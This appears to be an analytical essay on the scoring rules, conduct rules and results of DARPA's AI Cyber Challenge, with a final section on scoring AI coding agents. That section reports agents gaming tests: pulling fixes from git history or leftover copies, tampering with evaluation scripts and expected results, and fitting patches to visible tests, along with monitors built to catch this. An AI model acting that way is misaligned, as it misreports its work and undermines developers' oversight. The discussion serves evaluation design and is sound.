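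If verdicts had carried more weight, DARPA would have needed a real penalty for wrong ones. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong verdict would have reduced the average score for coin flipping to 0 and the score for always answering "correct" to 3. Before time deductions, 42-b3yond-6ug would have scored 7 with ten right and three wrong, the same as FuzzingBrain with seven right and none wrong. Shellphish would have scored 5 and Team Atlanta 4. A system would then have had reason to answer only when more than 50% confident, and the teams that stayed silent would have given up fewer points.

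## Conduct rules and audits for what the formula could not catch

DARPA admitted in its guides for the semifinal and the final that the organisers "cannot rule out loopholes" in the scoring, so it supplemented the formula with conduct rules, audits and the threat of disqualification.

DARPA also intended the semifinal scoring to encourage teams to work on finding and fixing flaws, not on "the analysis or defeat of the scoring algorithm". The phrase goes back to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) describe how they designed the scoring for that contest and how the competitors responded.

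### What the Cyber Grand Challenge rewarded

Each of the seven finalists' systems defended its own copies of a changing set of small programs, 82 in all, and attacked its rivals' copies. For each program in each of 96 rounds, the organisers multiplied three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program lost functions, slowed down or used more memory. The security score was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the program and 1 if any had. The evaluation score ranged from 1 to 2 and rose with the share of rivals the system had successfully attacked.

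A system that did nothing therefore earned 1 or 2 points out of a possible 4. A team that replaced a program with a patched version earned no points for that program for one round, during which rivals could study the new version. Competitors successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 programs, so teams would have scored more by waiting for a successful attack before patching anything. Every program contained a planted flaw, and the formula gave teams a reason to leave it there. AIxCC gave no points for inactivity, and it tested patches against the organisers' PoVs as well as the competitors'.

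Failed attacks carried no penalty in 2016, and a system could launch up to ten per round against each rival's copy of a program. An attack could succeed by revealing four bytes of secret data. When one team's system had no working attack, it guessed the bytes at random, and one of its guesses was correct.

The organisers measured memory and running time to discourage generic defences, which protect a program without correcting its flaw. But the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To make room for small increases, the organisers padded each program with an unnecessary PDF file and a calculation that processed it. Teams could delete the padding and use the freed resources for generic defences. Many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

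Other tricks targeted rivals. One team's attacks started an endless loop after scoring, which could slow the victim's other programs. Another team put a decoy flaw in most of its patched programs. The decoy was easy to find during analysis but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Some teams hid back doors in their patched programs in case a rival copied them, but no rival used one. In AIxCC, as Kim and colleagues note, each system worked separately on the organisers' challenges, so teams could not use these tricks against each other.

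Anyone could enter the qualifying round online, so a team could have registered fake teams to submit attacks that only its main entry knew how to block, raising that entry's security score. The organisers caught this problem before the round and gave a patched program no points unless it blocked at least one of the organisers' own attacks.

Price and colleagues advise designers to look for such strategies in advance by imagining teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack or act at random. They also recommend telling competitors exactly what the score measures. The organisers had kept some details of the performance measurements vague, partly to prevent gaming, and let teams learn about them through test submissions, but some teams drew the wrong conclusions.

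Even the basic formula was hard to find. According to the blog post *the only winning move*, the contest's broadcast gave two contradictory versions, and a search through the official documents led to a small graphic in a brochure.

DARPA was more open in AIxCC. Its *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview v1.0* (2023) invited public comments of up to 400 words on the draft formula. For the final, the organisers published every constant and shared their methods for grouping PoVs and selecting patches. This made it easier for teams to analyse the score, which the organisers had hoped to discourage in the semifinal guide. But teams cannot respond to incentives they do not understand, and the experience of 2016 suggests that secrecy causes mistakes without preventing tricks.

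### Points a system had not earned

Apart from the rules on forbidden fixes, four of the final's conduct rules directly concern unearned points. The first is a general ban on exploiting the scoring algorithm "without addressing vulnerabilities".

The last three words of that ban allow a good deal of strategy. According to Trail of Bits, Theori used a mathematical model to decide how many patches to submit without proof. This was analysis of the score, but the patches were attempts to fix flaws, so the ban would not obviously cover it. It also would not obviously cover a system that fixed the five shadowsocks overflows with five patches to earn 60 points instead of 20. The ban is better suited to tricks that leave the software as unsafe as before.

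The second rule concerned models that work like a lookup table. Many flaws in open-source software are public, so a team could train a model to recognise a project, recall its known flaws and submit an answer for each. This might have worked on dav1d, where the organisers used a published bug, but success would have been weak evidence that the system could find new ones.

DARPA banned custom models in the semifinal. For the final, it allowed them if the organisers approved them at least seven days before the round and could reproduce them from the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that only one team used a model it had fine-tuned. The other language models came from commercial providers, and the organisers could not inspect their training data in the same way.

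It was normal for systems to include some stored knowledge. Five finalists collected test inputs from public databases before the final and had their systems match them to the harnesses. Such inputs mainly give a fuzzer a good starting point because they already have the right format. But a collection could also include an input that had once crashed the same project, and using that input would differ little from using a lookup table.

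### Comparing code with its original

DARPA's third rule prohibited systems from using programming style to identify code written by the organisers, and from finding flaws by comparing a challenge with a separate copy of its code. Either method could reveal planted code without the system recognising the flaw in it.

For the semifinal, by contrast, DARPA first banned comparisons between versions of the code under a "No Diffing" rule, then dropped the rule in its March 2024 guide. By then it had decided to give systems each project's history of changes and ask them to identify the change that had introduced a flaw. DARPA explained that comparing versions is a common and valid technique, and that the organisers had altered the code and its history in ways that would probably make many comparisons less useful.

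The final still allowed the useful kind of comparison, since the organisers themselves supplied the list of changed lines in delta-scan challenges. The new rule restricted comparisons that were closer to looking up the answers. For example, comparing the organisers' version of Wireshark with the public version would isolate the organisers' changes. A developer searching for unknown flaws can't do this because there is no clean copy to compare against.

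This rule would have been hard to enforce against a language model. The organisers labelled the planted backdoors in curl, systemd and commons-compress with the word "flag", which security contests use for the hidden text that players must find. They also named a made-up protocol "totallyfineprotocl". Such names may make a model suspicious of the code, even if nobody has told it to look for signs of planted code. The points would then partly reflect the model's familiarity with security contests.

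The small size of the changes with planted flaws was another clue. A system that focused on small changes because of this clue would arguably have broken the rule, but the same behavior would have been legitimate if it focused on them because they take less time to search.

### Access to the competition's machines

The fourth rule banned tampering with the competition's infrastructure. A system that could alter its recorded results could score well without finding any flaws, however good the formula was. During the round, DARPA also let the systems connect only to the competition's server, approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the challenges. Teams could not use other computing services without approval, which also made it harder for people to help a system while it ran.

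DARPA's wording was firmest on tampering, which it said "will result in disqualification", while comparing code "will likely" do so. DARPA described exploiting the score and using lookup tables only as against the spirit of the competition, but the introduction to its list of examples said that all of them would lead to disqualification.

The organisers could also add rules at any time and judge teams by the competition's "underlying ethos". Such broad powers can cover unforeseen tricks, but they leave honest teams unsure of what is allowed. DARPA encouraged teams with doubts about a strategy to ask beforehand.

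### Logs, reviews and votes

The organisers planned to install sensors and keep auditable records to check that teams had followed the rules. Systems had to report their own use of language models, and the organisers used these reports to calculate each team's spending against its budget. The organisers had issued the access keys, so they could presumably have compared the reports with the providers' bills.

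Teams also had to keep every version of their system that competed in a repository provided by the organisers and release the code afterwards. Anyone could then inspect a trick that a team had programmed, but a shortcut that a language model had improvised during the round would appear only in the logs. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams uploaded their logs selectively, which made it hard to establish even why some systems had stopped working.

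*PatchIsland* reports that the organisers manually checked the submitted patches as part of their review after the round, so stopping the crash and passing the tests was not supposed to be enough. The number of patches they rejected at this stage is unknown.

DARPA created an arbitration process for disputes during a round. The organisers would first take the problem to DARPA's leadership, which could decide it or refer it to the teams. If the leadership referred it, the organisers would post a description with a fixed list of options, the teams would have 24 hours to consider it, and each team's leader would vote by email. The programme manager would break a tie.

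The stated purpose of the vote was to avoid the appearance of bias, but a vote among competitors has its own bias, since each team can work out which option helps its score. Challenges lasted only 6 or 12 hours, so voting was also too slow to settle a problem with a challenge before its deadline, though it could decide how to score the challenge.

DARPA is not known to have disqualified a finalist or held such a vote, and Zhang and colleagues list final scores for all seven teams. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody cheated, because a successful trick might have gone unnoticed. The rules may have worked mainly as a deterrent, because the companies and university teams had to publish their code, and cheating would have risked their reputations for a few extra points.

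### Breaking a rival's patch

Trail of Bits openly described the tactic of submitting PoVs that might break other teams' patches, since a patch had to stop every team's PoVs. The table shows how this could affect a rival that had immediately proved, patched and bundled one flaw and submitted nothing else in the challenge. The second and third rows differ because the rules did not make clear whether a bundle was still correct if its patch stopped the rival's own PoV but not another team's.

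| Result for the rival | PoV | Patch | Bundle | Accuracy multiplier | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch stops every input | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 12.00 |
| Patch fails, bundle counts as correct | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
| Patch fails, bundle counts as wrong | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rival would lose at least 9 points. Second and third place finished 8.7 points apart, so a single broken patch could have cost a team $1.5 million, the difference between the $3 million and $1.5 million prizes that OpenSSF reports.

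The attacker would lose little, because duplicate PoVs were neutral. If it submitted the extra input soon after its first PoV for the flaw, the time multiplier would lower its score by only a fraction of a point.

This tactic works only against patches that leave a crash in place, and a developer would want to know about that crash before accepting the patch, whatever the attacker's motive. DARPA had pooled the inputs to find such crashes, and the tactic made the test of every patch stricter. It looks like gaming because the attacker gives up a fraction of a point to make somebody else lose several, but it would become harmful mainly if the organisers had wrongly grouped two different flaws.

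More troubling, the same rule created an incentive to withhold the inputs that developers most need. A PoV also counted against the patches of the system that submitted it. If a system found an input that broke its own patch and could not write a better patch, it would lose the patch's points by submitting the input, but might keep them by withholding it, provided that no other team found a similar input.

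Trail of Bits' system tested its PoVs against existing patches, presumably its own, so it could have faced this choice. DARPA could have offered a small reward for an input that breaks a patch, but it would have had to limit the reward to rivals' patches, because otherwise a system could submit weak patches and collect points for breaking them. Such a reward would still not have been enough to make a system expose its own mistakes.

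Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future competition could let systems attack one another's patches directly. In AIxCC, systems could not see their rivals' patches, so they had to submit varied inputs in case one worked. The Cyber Grand Challenge did let systems download rivals' patched programs, partly so that they could find flaws the patches had accidentally introduced. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting such a flaw. Today's systems would probably do better, but the organisers would again have to deal with decoys and back doors.

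## What the seven systems did and what decided their scores

Every finalist submitted PoVs as soon as it had them, but the teams handled patches very differently. This was largely because, under the rules, a second PoV for the same flaw didn't affect the score, while a second patch counted as inaccurate.

### Proofs of vulnerability at once

A working PoV lost value over time, so a system gained nothing by holding one back. But all seven systems filtered out duplicates before submitting, because a late duplicate could lose points, as lkmidas notes.

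Most teams compared crash reports to find duplicates. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug used the method of ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on a large scale. Theori and FuzzingBrain compared the crashes first and then asked a language model which of the remaining ones were the same. FuzzingBrain's system sent every PoV and patch through one submission service that removed duplicates, according to a talk by the research group O2Lab.

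Lacrosse compared inputs by their hashes, short codes computed from their bytes, so it could detect only identical files. Two overlong names that differed by one letter would both pass this check, which is presumably why the system submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw.

A filter can also be too strict. After the second rehearsal, 42-b3yond-6ug tried the organisers' method of comparing stack traces, and then a language model. Both sometimes treated separate bugs as one, so the team went back to comparing the place and type of each crash and concentrated on removing duplicate patches. This suited the rules, because discarding a flaw could lose a team far more points than submitting a duplicate PoV.

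### Choosing which patches to send

To avoid submitting several patches for one flaw, the systems from Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug tested patches against many crashes and looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped every crash.

Suppose a system has recorded three crashes. Patch A stops crashes 1 and 2, patch B stops only crash 2, and patch C stops only crash 3. A and C together stop all three crashes, so the system submits those two and discards B.

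The fuzzer keeps finding crashes after the system has submitted patch A to the organisers. If it finds a fourth crash with the same cause as the first two, and A does not stop it, A was incomplete. The system can write a better patch, but A will still count as inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways the systems handled new crashes. Team Atlanta's and 42-b3yond-6ug's systems looked only for patches that covered the new crashes. Trail of Bits' and Shellphish's recalculated the whole set of patches, which could produce a better selection but risked a second patch for a flaw they had already fixed.

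Shellphish reduced this risk by waiting at least an hour before submitting and by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes. All 11 of its counted patches were correct, but it lost roughly 3 to 5 points in total by waiting. Team Atlanta submitted its patches without the wait and got 6 of 37 wrong, but lost only 0.4 points to the accuracy penalty in the final. Shellphish's delay therefore probably lost more points than it saved, unless it helped the system find complete patches that it would otherwise have missed.

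Another approach was 42-b3yond-6ug's "super patches", each of which fixes several bugs. Trail of Bits admired them and thought they turned the accuracy penalty into an advantage. That is true if the bugs are really one flaw, but narrow patches earn more if the bugs are separate.

### Speculating on patches without proof

Trail of Bits and Shellphish never submitted a patch without a PoV. Team Atlanta's system could write such patches, but the team disabled this feature before the final to avoid accuracy penalties. Kim and colleagues write in their technical report that any false submission would significantly reduce the overall score, but the formula penalized occasional errors much less than that.

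Theori was bolder, partly because of how its system worked. Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as the only finalist with a complete process for producing PoVs without fuzzing or similar techniques. According to lkmidas, who watched the team's interview, the process began with tools that scanned the code and listed suspected bugs, nearly all of them false alarms. Language models then narrowed the list until about half of the remaining entries were real bugs. One agent then tried to write a PoV while another wrote a patch, so the system could have a patch ready for a bug it failed to trigger.

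RoboDuck held these patches for at least 45 minutes, and whether it submitted them depended on its earlier success with flaws it had proved. Trail of Bits understood from the interview that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by a PoV.

The formula supports that ratio. A system that immediately proves, patches and bundles one flaw earns 12 points. If it then adds two speculative patches, it loses 0.31 points when both are wrong and gains up to 6 when one is right.

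FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also submitted patches without proof, but later in each challenge. Before submitting a patch, FuzzingBrain had a language model judge whether it fixed the flaw, and fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds. Lacrosse relied on agreement among several language models.

Speculative patches did repair some software. Carney's slides from the awards ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list 11 real Java flaws that the systems patched, three of them without a PoV.

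### Scores and accuracy

The table gives the results that Zhang and colleagues report. The penalty column shows how many points the accuracy multiplier removed and what share of each team's score that was.

| Team | Final score | Accuracy penalty | Correct PoVs | Correct patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 (0.1%) | 43 of 43 (100%) | 31 of 37 (83.8%) |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 (0.3%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
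| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 (7.2%) | 34 of 55 (61.8%) | 20 of 63 (31.7%) |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 13.5 (8.1%) | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 (0.1%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 (0.3%) | 41 of 45 (91.1%) | 3 of 4 (75.0%) |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 (10.7%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33.3%) |

The four teams that calculated a minimal set of patches got at least 75% of their patches right. The other three got at most a third right, but they were also the only teams that submitted patches without proof, so the results can't show whether that or the lack of a minimal set lowered their accuracy more.

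Zhang and colleagues had ties to the competition they studied. Several belonged to Team Atlanta, and others to FuzzingBrain, Lacrosse or Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition for DARPA. A gift from Team Atlanta also helped fund the study. There is little reason to doubt the scores, which come from the official database and match DARPA's scoreboard. The explanations deserve more caution, particularly when competitors describe a rival's strategy as aggressive or their own system as reliable. However, the study also reports Team Atlanta's failures, and the researchers consulted all seven teams.

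### How Theori came third

Before the accuracy penalty, Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits. The category scores in this comparison come from Carney's slides.

| | Theori | Trail of Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| PoVs | 58.1 | 52.5 |
| Patches | 110.3 | 101.2 |
| SARIF assessments | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Bundles | 53.6 | 65.3 |
| Total before the penalty | 227.0 | 220.0 |
| Accuracy penalty | −16.3 | −0.6 |
| Final score | 210.7 | 219.4 |

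The penalty turned Theori's lead of 7 points into a deficit of 8.7, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The day after the results, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that it believed accuracy had been a determining factor in its second place. The table supports this, but the contest was so close that many other things could have changed the order, such as Theori proving, patching and bundling one more flaw early in a challenge.

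About half of Theori's counted submissions were wrong. The share was about 48% by Zhang and colleagues' counts and 56% by Carney's scoreboard. Both figures are consistent with 76 correct submissions, so the sources seem to differ only in the number of errors counted.

Theori still lost only 7.2% of its points, mainly because the curve is so flat. Even a system that is wrong half the time in every challenge loses only about 6%.

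Zhang and colleagues found that Theori and FuzzingBrain each submitted most of their wrong patches in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. The bursts did not affect the teams' points from other challenges.

Theori's two-to-one ratio of speculative to proved patches does not fully explain why only 31.7% of its patches were right. If every proved patch worked and every speculative one failed, a third would be right, which is close to the actual figure. But the bursts do not fit a steady policy of two guesses per proved flaw, and speculation about patches cannot explain the 21 PoVs Theori submitted that did not count as correct.

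Theori's patches without proof may have earned back the points it lost to the penalty. Its correct patches earned an average of 5.5 points each before the penalty, so three successful patches without proof would have roughly offset the 16.3-point loss. The published totals do not separate such patches from the rest.

### Why a stricter rule can't be applied afterwards

A stricter multiplier would have taken more points from Theori, but its overall error rate is not enough to calculate how many, because the loss depends on which challenges the errors were in and how many points Theori had earned on them.

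A hypothetical system that makes 80 correct and 80 wrong submissions would earn 240 points for the correct ones, spread evenly over 20 challenges, before the penalty. The table shows how many points it would lose under the final's curve and under two stricter rules: the one in the March version of the guide, and a multiplier equal to the share of submissions that are correct.

| Where the 80 errors occur | Final's curve | March version | Plain ratio |
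|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly across the 20 challenges | 15.0 | 60.0 | 120.0 |
| In two of the 20 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| In one of the 20 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| In other challenges, where it has no points | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The system is right half the time in every row. Under the final's curve, spreading the errors evenly lowers the score about as much as concentrating them in two challenges, and both losses are close to Theori's. Under the March version, spreading them evenly reduces it three times as much as concentrating them.

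Based on the actual penalties, the same submissions would have earned Theori between 166 and 211 points under the March version, and Trail of Bits between 208 and 219. The lower figure for each team assumes the same error rate in every challenge where it scored. The higher figure assumes that the errors were concentrated in challenges where nearly all its submissions were wrong, so a steeper curve could have removed few further points. Trail of Bits would very probably have stayed ahead, but the ranges overlap slightly.

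Results for each challenge would make it possible to recalculate the scores under another rule, but they wouldn't show how the teams would have ranked, because the teams would have behaved differently under that rule. Theori used a mathematical model to choose its number of speculative patches, and the model would presumably have given a smaller number if the penalty had been harsher.

### Systems that stopped working

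The accuracy penalty decided second place, but it doesn't account for Team Atlanta's 173-point lead over the next team. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to reliability.

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Team Atlanta's system scored in all of them. Trail of Bits' system was competitive at first but scored little after the third phase, and Theori's scoring declined after the fourth. Lacrosse's system was mostly inactive after the early phases.

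The most likely cause for Trail of Bits and Theori is a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Each of its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes, and the total of roughly a terabyte could fill a system's disks if it did not manage storage carefully. Theori's system may also have failed to clear away finished work, since its logs show language models still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. The logs are too incomplete to confirm either hypothesis.

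The rehearsals had given warning that a strong system could fail. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that the company's system was the best in the first rehearsal, with perfect accuracy and about $1,000 spent out of $30,000, and then "crashed hard" in the second.

42-b3yond-6ug made stability its main goal. In the semifinal, its system scored nothing on some challenges because of errors while building the software. For the final, the team assembled a test set of around 80 known bugs in 40 projects. But developers kept adding features, which usually forced the testers to start again, so they rarely ran the system for long without interruption.

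The team then lost most of its patch points to a bug in patch submission. Its system had 41 correct PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta's 43, but just three correct patches. Fifteen more patches with correct bundles would have earned about 119 points, at the average value of the system's own PoVs and patches, and moved it from sixth place to second.

The duplicate rule may have contributed to this. If the bug was in the components the team added late to filter out duplicate patches, the team indirectly lost far more points because of the rule than the 0.3 it lost through the multiplier.

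Some systems that ran to the end still had failures. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly, and its system spent only $2,900 of the available $50,000. Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on Apache POI, where the organisers had planted seven flaws.

Team Atlanta had planned for partial failure. Its system consisted of three separate bug-finding systems, one for C, one for Java and one for both, so lkmidas expected the others to keep going if one broke down. The team's *Atlantis Infrastructure* lists running for weeks without intervention among the main requirements. In another post, the team recalls feeling more relief than excitement at winning, because the competition had demanded "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new ideas.

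Spending explains the scores less well. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent the most on computing and language models, $103,300, compared with $39,600 for Trail of Bits and $31,800 for Theori. But FuzzingBrain spent more than either of those two, $75,400, and came fourth. Trail of Bits calculated that Theori had the lowest cost per point, $151, compared with $263 for Team Atlanta. Spending also depends on reliability, because a system spends nothing more once it stops working.

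### What ordinary fuzzing could find

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without any language model, to see how hard the planted flaws were to find. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and combined the results of three runs. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws.

They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many Java programs accept only carefully structured input, which random changes tend to break. A large share of the Java flaws also involved timeouts or running out of memory, and the fuzzers started with poorer sample inputs.

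The test was easier than the competition in one respect. The researchers ran the fuzzers only on harnesses they knew could reach a planted flaw, while the finalists' systems had to divide their effort among about 300 harnesses.

Together, the finalists' systems proved 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Fifteen of these were in delta-scan challenges, where a language model could use the list of changed lines to narrow its search. Triggering some of the flaws required an input that followed a complicated file format or passed through URL encoding before it reached the faulty code. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of the improvement, since Trail of Bits, Theori and FuzzingBrain had added little else to basic fuzzing.

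Finding flaws by fuzzing would not have earned many points by itself, because the scoring rules gave so much weight to repair. A system that immediately submitted PoVs for all 34 flaws and nothing else would have scored 68 points, fewer than every finalist except Lacrosse.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system which reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. A rough calculation makes this plausible. At Theori's average values, 34 PoVs would earn 58 points and each correct patch with its bundle would add 9, so about 17 patches would have been enough to pass Theori's final score. In the laboratory, the simple agent correctly patched 31 flaws, although it was given a working PoV for each. The hard part was keeping the whole process running on dozens of unfamiliar projects for six days.

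The ranking doesn't reliably show which team had the best techniques for finding or fixing flaws. A system could score low because it couldn't solve the challenges, because it wasn't running, or because its patches were lost before reaching the server. The accuracy penalty reflected only how accurate a team's submissions were, and it changed the scores of five of the seven teams by about a point or less.

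### Why the headline numbers differ

CyberScoop and other outlets reported that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised both rates. The 43 patched flaws make up 68% of the corrected total.

Carney's slides count 53 challenges in 28 projects, which matches the 48 scored challenges plus the five unscored ones without harnesses. The seven flaws that later disappeared from the total may have been in those five challenges, where no system could have submitted a PoV. This is a guess, but it would explain why the number of planted flaws found stayed at 54.

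The reported number of real vulnerabilities rose after the ceremony. DARPA first reported 18, with 6 in C and 12 in Java, and said it would release more information once the projects' developers had been told. Zhang and colleagues, using updated competition data, list 25, with 10 in C and 15 in Java. The number the systems patched rose from 11 to 12. Part of the difference may come from how the analysts grouped the crashes, since the organisers had no patches of their own for real vulnerabilities.

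The totals also combine the work of all seven systems. *Our Key Achievements in DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), by the team All You Need Is Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain), reports 28 vulnerabilities, 6 of them real, so the team's system found 22 of the 63 planted flaws, or 35%. Team Atlanta had the most correct PoVs, but its 43 also included real flaws, so even the winner found less than 70% of the planted ones.

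DARPA's slides compare the final's results with those of the semifinal, in which the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems had certainly improved, but the comparison exaggerates how much. In the semifinal they had about four hours for each project and budgets that lkmidas recalls as hundreds of times smaller than in the final, and they could not patch a flaw they had not first proved.

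## Using the same rules to reward AI agents for verified outcomes

An AI agent that searches code can file dozens of reports in one session, and anyone who pays for its work or trains it has to give that session a numerical score. The final's formula is one way to do this, but it relied on several features of the contest that ordinary software development may lack.

### One session, five scores

Suppose an agent searches a project and files 40 reports. Only 15 reproduce, and those 15 concern only 4 distinct flaws. The agent also writes 6 patches. Three each fix a different flaw and hold up against inputs the agent has never seen, two fail against such inputs, and one fails a functional test.

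Under the final's rules, the session has 7 accurate submissions (4 PoVs and 3 patches) and 27 inaccurate ones (25 false reports and 2 patches). The 11 duplicate reports and the patch that failed the functional test are neutral. At full time value and without bundles, the score is

(4 × 2 + 3 × 6) × [1 − (27 ÷ 34)⁴] = 26 × 0.602 ≈ 15.7

Without the 25 false reports, it would be about 25.9. The table compares this session with three others that would score very differently on the same measures.

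| Measure | Session above | Same work, no errors or duplicates | 40 inputs for one flaw, no patches | 13 minor crashes, no patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports filed | 40 | 4 | 40 | 13 |
| Reports that reproduce | 15 | 4 | 40 | 13 |
| Distinct flaws | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Flaws fixed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final's formula | 15.7 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 |

Rewarding every report would give the careful agent in the second column a tenth as much as the careless one for the same useful work. Rewarding only reproducible reports would stop agents from inventing flaws, but the third session would then score highest of the four. Rewarding each distinct flaw would remove the gain from duplicates, but an agent could still do well by collecting easy crashes and repairing nothing.

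The number of flaws fixed is the hardest of the simple counts to inflate. But rewarding an agent for that count alone gives it no reason to report a flaw it can prove but not repair, or to avoid errors. An agent that submitted 300 patches to get three right would receive the same reward as one that submitted only those three.

The final's formula handles the first three sessions sensibly, but it gives the fourth the same score as the second because 13 PoVs are worth as much as 4 PoVs and 3 patches. An agent working on ordinary software chooses which flaws to pursue, whereas the AIxCC organisers chose most of them.

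Anyone using the formula elsewhere would need a test that takes few resources to run and that the agent can't alter, a way to group findings, inputs the agent hasn't seen, and a penalty for errors.

### A test the agent cannot alter

A proof of concept is weak evidence until the recipient runs it. In May 2025, the curl project received a report of an attack on its HTTP/3 code, with a proof of concept and debugger output. According to LWN, the function named in the report did not exist and the debugger session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on it.

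Coding agents can also cheat when the tests are actually run. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes three cases from early experiments. On a task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, a model used the version-control command `git show` to retrieve the developers' fix. In another environment, a model copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. In the third, a model recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the resulting import errors. The researchers removed the leaked copies and protected the test files.

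The most detailed numbers come from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training tasks made from past changes to public projects. The researchers restored each project to its state before the change, asked the agent to solve the problem, and rewarded it if the tests passed. They had already removed later history and cut off network access where a task did not need it. An automated review of the agent's attempts still found many suspicious actions:

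| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attempts | 100% | 60% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Searching the project's history | 21% | 57% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8% | 41% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7% | 62% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4% | 72% |
| Tampering with the expected test results | 4% | 47% |

Most of these actions, with the clear exception of retrieving the solution, were associated with a below-average pass rate. This may be because the protections worked, or because agents try such things more often on tasks they are failing.

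The team then added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that watched how the agent reached its answer. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the total pass rate, that total fell from about 69% to 61%, and the agent would have seemed worse to anyone who looked only at the number of tests passed.

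*Multi-step SWE* (2026), an evaluation of whether agents can keep building on their own code, is an example of a more careful test. It runs the agent's code under a user account that can't write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. It stops all the agent's processes before calculating the reward. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the agent gets zero for that step.

Some of the test suites are public, so an agent could store the right answers and return them without doing the calculation. The evaluation therefore adds altered tests for tasks that upgrade software to a new version. One set, for the Ethereum blockchain, has different account balances and computation limits. During development, the researchers also attacked their own tests, looking for submissions that would earn a reward without doing the work.

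These precautions matter less when agents search for unknown flaws, because there is no fix to look up. The bigger obstacle then is that much software has no harness.

An agent that writes its own harness controls part of the test. A harness could pass `read_name` a three-byte message and give its size as 5,000. If the first byte gives the name's length as ten, the function will read past the end of the message, even after a developer has fixed the overflow. The mistake is in the harness, and no user of the program could trigger it. To prevent this, a human could approve each harness, or the test could accept only crashes caused by something an outsider can send, such as a file or a network message.

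Neither solution removes every unrealistic crash. Programs can combine the functions and options of curl's library in an almost unlimited number of ways, and Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that AI models find sequences nobody is likely to use. A scorer would need to know which uses the developers support.

### Why the threat of disqualification does not work in training

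DARPA's conduct rules could deter tricks because the competitors were people, who could read the rules and decide that a trick was not worth the risk.

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train coding agents, has no such step. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any tricks that go undetected. Developers can discard a model that cheats, but that threat does not change which behaviour earned the reward.

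Developers can change the reward itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each patch from a coding model in a separate environment, so that changes the agent had made to its own environment could not affect the result. A second model then examined the patches that passed, and any it classified as cheating received zero reward.

Scoring a caught trick as zero is a weak penalty on hard tasks, because an honest failure also earns zero. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point and a trick always passes the tests unless a judge catches it. If honest work succeeds on 20% of attempts, it earns more on average than the trick only if the judge catches the trick more than 80% of the time. If honest work succeeds on only 2% of attempts, the judge has to catch the trick more than 98% of the time.

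Subtracting a point for each trick the judge catches would lower these thresholds to 40% and 49%. But the agent would also lose a point whenever the judge mistook an honest solution for a trick. Training would still reward tricks the judge can't recognise, whatever the penalty.

The Qwen researchers go further, arguing that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model improves, so developers must keep improving the checks too. Their results support the need for monitoring, but they come from one developer's models and can't show that every fixed test will eventually fail. A test that reruns an input and looks for a crash is much harder to fool than a suite of visible tests, though the agent may still exploit what the test doesn't check.

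DARPA's accuracy multiplier would also need changing for training, because it can't lower a score of zero. An agent that files 25 false reports and finds nothing would score the same as one that correctly files none, so training would not teach the model to avoid filing false reports when it has found nothing.

### Counting flaws that nobody planted

The AIxCC organisers could use their own patches for the planted flaws to help group crashes, but an unknown flaw has no patch until someone writes one.

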